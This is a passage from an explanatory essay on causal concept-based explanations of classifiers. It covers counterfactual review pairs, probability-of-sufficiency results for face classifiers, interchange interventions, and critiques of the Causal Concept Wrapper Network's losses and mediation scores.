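These pairs make it possible to measure a concept's effect on a single case. The individual causal concept effect is the classifier's output for the rewritten review minus its output for the original. To score an explanation method, Abraham and colleagues compare the effect it predicts with the measured one:

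error = average distance between the measured effect and the predicted effect.

Suppose a classifier lowers its rating from four stars to three when the review is changed to describe the lobster as terrible, so the measured effect is −1. An explanation method that predicts −2 would be right about human readers, whose rating fell by two stars, but wrong about the classifier. Because the dataset contains both effects, we can tell whether an explanation accurately describes the model or only what people think.

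Abraham and colleagues tested several leading explanation methods, including TCAV and the difference in average output, against a simple baseline. For each rewritten review, the baseline finds a real review by another diner with the same four aspect labels and uses the classifier's output for that review instead. The researchers report that most of the methods could not beat this baseline. An explanation can therefore use familiar concepts and still predict the effect of changing them less accurately than a lookup of a similar case.

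The same pairs could test whether a concept bottleneck model's concepts are named accurately. If the model's "food" concept measures only the reviewer's opinion of the food, overwriting it with "negative" should give the same output as running the model on the review edited to criticize the food. The test would still depend on the writers who edited the reviews, since they may have changed a review's tone along with its opinion of the food.

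### Which other concepts may change?

Goyal and colleagues and the restaurant reviews hold all other concepts fixed. This leaves out any effect that one concept has through another. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* includes these effects by combining three parts:

- the classifier to explain
- a causal model of how the concepts affect one another
- a generator that turns concept values, together with the unnamed features of the original image, into a new image.

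For example, to measure the effect of old age on a face classifier, the program sets "young" to no. The causal model then computes how likely gray hair and glasses now are, the generator produces the possible faces, and the classifier classifies each one.

The researchers argue that this total effect is a more consistent measure than the direct effect, which holds the other concepts fixed. If "young" is the only concept on the list, all of its effect on the classifier is direct. If the list also includes gray hair and glasses, part of the effect passes through them, and the direct effect shrinks. If the list includes every visible sign of age, the direct effect is zero. The total effect is the same in all three cases. Two developers who explain the same classifier with different concept lists could therefore both correctly report very different direct effects for age.

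The framework reports effects as a probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that changing a concept would have changed the classifier's answer for a given image:

P(new answer after do(C = c′) | this image and its present answer).

The table gives the average of this probability for faces that a classifier had judged to be young.

| Change | Probability that the answer becomes "old" |
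|---|---|
| Hair turns gray | 31.8% |
| Person puts on glasses | 0.2% |
| Person takes off makeup | 0.0% |
| Person is old, which may also change hair and glasses | 97.2% |

Gray hair changed the answer for 58.0% of the men but only 18.1% of the women. An auditor might want to investigate this difference, but the researchers acknowledge that their generator drew gray hair relatively badly, which may have contributed to the result.

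In a second classifier, which judged attractiveness, the causal links between concepts noticeably changed the measured effect of makeup. For young women without makeup whom the classifier had judged unattractive, adding makeup alone changed the answer with a probability of 35.3%. The probability rose to 41.0% when makeup could also affect how the nose and eyebrows looked.

The framework and TCAV gave different results for arched eyebrows. Among men without them whom the classifier had judged unattractive, TCAV found that a step towards arched eyebrows raised the attractiveness score for 97.7%, but drawing them in changed the classifier's answer for only 0.3%. These results may be compatible, since a small step can raise a score without changing the answer. However, removing arched eyebrows from men who had them changed the answer to "attractive" for 21.4%, while TCAV predicted that removal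 would almost never help. The researchers suggest that TCAV had picked up other features that go together with arched eyebrows.

Calculating a probability of sufficiency requires more than a causal graph and data. In the earlier example, 60% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers have bronchitis, and the probability of sufficiency is the chance that smoking would have given bronchitis to a non-smoker who doesn't have it. If smoking never prevents bronchitis, the extra 30% of people who get it as smokers all come from the 70% who are healthy as non-smokers, so the probability is 0.3/0.7, or 43%. But the same rates could arise if smoking protected the 30% who would otherwise be ill and caused bronchitis in 60% of the population. The probability would then be 0.6/0.7, or 86%. No amount of data on smoking and bronchitis rates can distinguish between these cases.

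The researchers narrowed the possibilities with assumptions, such as that nobody has gray hair when young but not when old. They also calculated the range of answers that the graph and data allow without such assumptions. For makeup, the range was narrow, from 40.1% to 44.2%. They warn that for rare cases it can extend from 0% to 100%, so two causal models that fit the data equally well can give opposite explanations of the same prediction.

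The generator also treats age as a yes-or-no property, so an edit meant to change only the eyebrows can make a middle-aged face look younger too. Any resulting change in the model's output would then be attributed to the eyebrows. The researchers checked for such side effects only by looking at the images.

### Swapping values between two inputs

Another kind of test, the interchange intervention, is done inside the network and requires no new images. A researcher who suspects that certain units represent a concept runs the network on two inputs, copies the values of those units from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as it should if they do represent it.

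Suppose a network predicts whether a patient is breathless, and a researcher believes it works as follows:

- lung disease = tuberculosis or lung cancer
- breathless = lung disease or bronchitis.

Suppose a researcher thinks that one group of units in a network represents "lung disease". She runs the network on a healthy patient, for whom it predicts no breathlessness, and on a patient with tuberculosis. She then copies the values of those units from the tuberculosis patient's run into the healthy patient's run. If the units represent "lung disease", the network should now predict that the healthy patient is breathless.

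One successful swap isn't enough to show that the units hold the named concept, because they might hold something else that gives the same result. The table shows the output each possibility would produce.

| Patient who receives the values | Patient who supplies them | Units hold "lung disease" | Units hold "lung cancer" | Units hold the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Lung cancer | Breathless | Breathless | Breathless |
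| Healthy | Tuberculosis | Breathless | Not breathless | Breathless |
| Bronchitis | Healthy | Breathless | Breathless | Not breathless |

Only "lung disease" passes all three tests. The method also avoids the problem of choosing a number to enter, which clamping requires. The network produced the copied values for a real patient, though it may never have produced them alongside the other patient's remaining values.

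Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, to check whether a network follows a simple causal model such as the two rules above. Abraham and colleagues cite the Geiger team's finding that a probe, which only detects whether a concept is present in a network, can't reliably show whether the network uses it. A swap can show this because researchers change the units and observe the result.

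Geiger and colleagues later used swaps for training too. A developer writes a causal model and trains the network to give the output that this model predicts after each swap. The causal proxy models of Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2023) apply a related idea to text classifiers. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* describes them as stand-ins that learn from pairs of original and rewritten texts. Changing a concept in the stand-in simulates how the original classifier would respond to the rewritten text. As with *DiConStruct*, a stand-in that predicts these responses well may still compute them differently from the classifier.

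A network can pass every swap test and still be causally unreliable, since the causal model it follows may be wrong about the world.

### Training concepts to account for the output

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* introduces the Causal Concept Wrapper Network, which trains concepts to have particular effects on the output. It wraps an existing network, whose weights stay fixed, and doesn't require a causal graph or rewritten inputs.

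A concept encoder turns the network's last internal layer into one vector per concept. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, shows whether the concept is present, and its direction can describe how the concept appears in a particular input. A second part, the head, computes the output from the vectors. A concept with a vector of zeros adds nothing to the output, although removing it still changes how much weight the head gives to the others.

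After initial training on the task and the concept labels, the researchers add three main losses.

- **Necessity.** Concepts that are absent should not affect the output. The program replaces an absent concept's vector with one that a separate model generates to represent the concept as present. The loss penalises any change in the output.
- **Sufficiency.** Concepts that are present should account for the whole output. The program switches each one on alone, adds up their separate effects and penalises any difference from the correct output.
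- **Independence.** The separate effects of all the concepts should add up to their combined effect.

An optional fourth loss requires each of n present concepts to have at least 1/n of the total effect, so that one concept doesn't account for all of it.

For example, suppose an aircraft's controller outputs a pitch command of 0 with no concepts present, 0.5 with only "climb" and 0.2 with only "lead pursuit". If the correct command with both is 0.7 and the controller outputs 0.7, the sufficiency and independence losses are zero. If the controller outputs 0.9, the independence loss is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04.

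Independence is a strong requirement, because real causes often interact. In the staircase example, raising either switch alone turns the light on, so each has an effect of 1. Their effects add up to 2, but raising both leaves the light off, so the independence loss would penalise a model for using the correct rule.

The necessity loss conflicts even more directly with how people use concept bottleneck models. For a patient without a bone spur, it trains the model to give the same answer after someone switches "bone spur" on. A user who wanted to know what would happen if the patient developed a bone spur would see no change in the output. The idea that absent concepts should have no effect is also questionable. For example, the absence of a fracture is the reason a patient doesn't need a plaster cast.

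Necessity can also conflict with the other losses. "Climb" has to affect the output during a climb to satisfy sufficiency, but switching it on during a dive should do nothing. If effects add up, one number for "climb" can hardly satisfy both requirements, but a vector can, as long as the generated vectors point in a different direction from the real ones. The results fit this explanation. With 16 numbers per concept, the losses raised the researchers' main score by 8.1 percentage points on an aircraft task and 11.8 on a driving task. With one number per concept, the changes were −0.9 and 2.4 points.

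### What the wrapper network's scores measure

To measure the effects, the researchers use mediation analysis, a method from economics and medicine that divides a cause's total effect among the routes it takes:

total effect = direct effect + effects through each intermediate variable + interactions.

In the smoking example, this would separate the 20 points of direct effect on breathlessness from the 18 that pass through bronchitis. In the wrapper network, the intermediate variables are the concept vectors, and the direct effect is zero because the input can affect the output only through them.

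The main score is the share of the effect that passes through the concepts present in a case. In the aircraft task, one plane follows another, and the concepts are pilots' terms for its manoeuvres, such as "climb" and "lag pursuit". In the driving task, the concepts are "straight", "left" and "right". The researchers compared the wrapper with an older version, which uses one number per concept, and with Koh and colleagues' model on the bird photographs.

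| Model | Aircraft | Driving | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper with the new losses | 94.5% | 89.8% | not run |
| Wrapper without them | 88.1% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Older wrapper | 50.0% | 33.1% | not run |
| Concept bottleneck model | not run | not run | 41.6% |

Most of the advantage over the older models therefore comes from the network's design rather than the new losses. The older wrapper predicted the aircraft concepts almost as accurately as the new one, so accurate concept predictions don't guarantee a high score.

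In the driving experiment, the new wrapper had a higher task error than the older one (0.0419 compared with 0.0015), although both could drive around the track. Using 16 numbers per concept reduced the new wrapper's error to 0.0031 but also lowered its score to 71.9%.

The bird result also partly follows from the design. The researchers set each concept to "absent" in turn and recorded the change in the output. In the wrapper, an absent concept already has a vector close to zero, so setting it to "absent" changes almost nothing. In the standard bottleneck, absent concepts accounted for 58.4% of the total effect, but an average photograph had only about 7 of the 112 concepts, so each present concept still had roughly ten times the effect of an absent one. The underlying network had also seen about 80% of the test images during its own training.

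More seriously, the aircraft score doesn't measure what happens when a concept changes from absent to present. To score "lead pursuit", the program takes cases of lead pursuit during a climb and similar cases during a dive, swaps the "lead pursuit" vectors between them, and records the change in the output. Lead pursuit is present in both cases, so a hard concept would have the same value in both, and swapping it would have no effect. Any measured effect must come from other information in the vectors, so a high score is compatible with severe leakage.

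A test with a placebo concept, which should have no bearing on the task, supports this concern. When the researchers added one to the aircraft model, 98.2% of the effect passed through it without the new losses and 28.2% with them, though none should have. Task error was about the same in both versions. In the driving task, the placebo's share was 34.6% with the losses.

The researchers state that all these are effects within the model, and they leave effects in the data-generating process to future work. Their network also has the flat structure of a standard bottleneck, so it can't reproduce effects of one concept on another.
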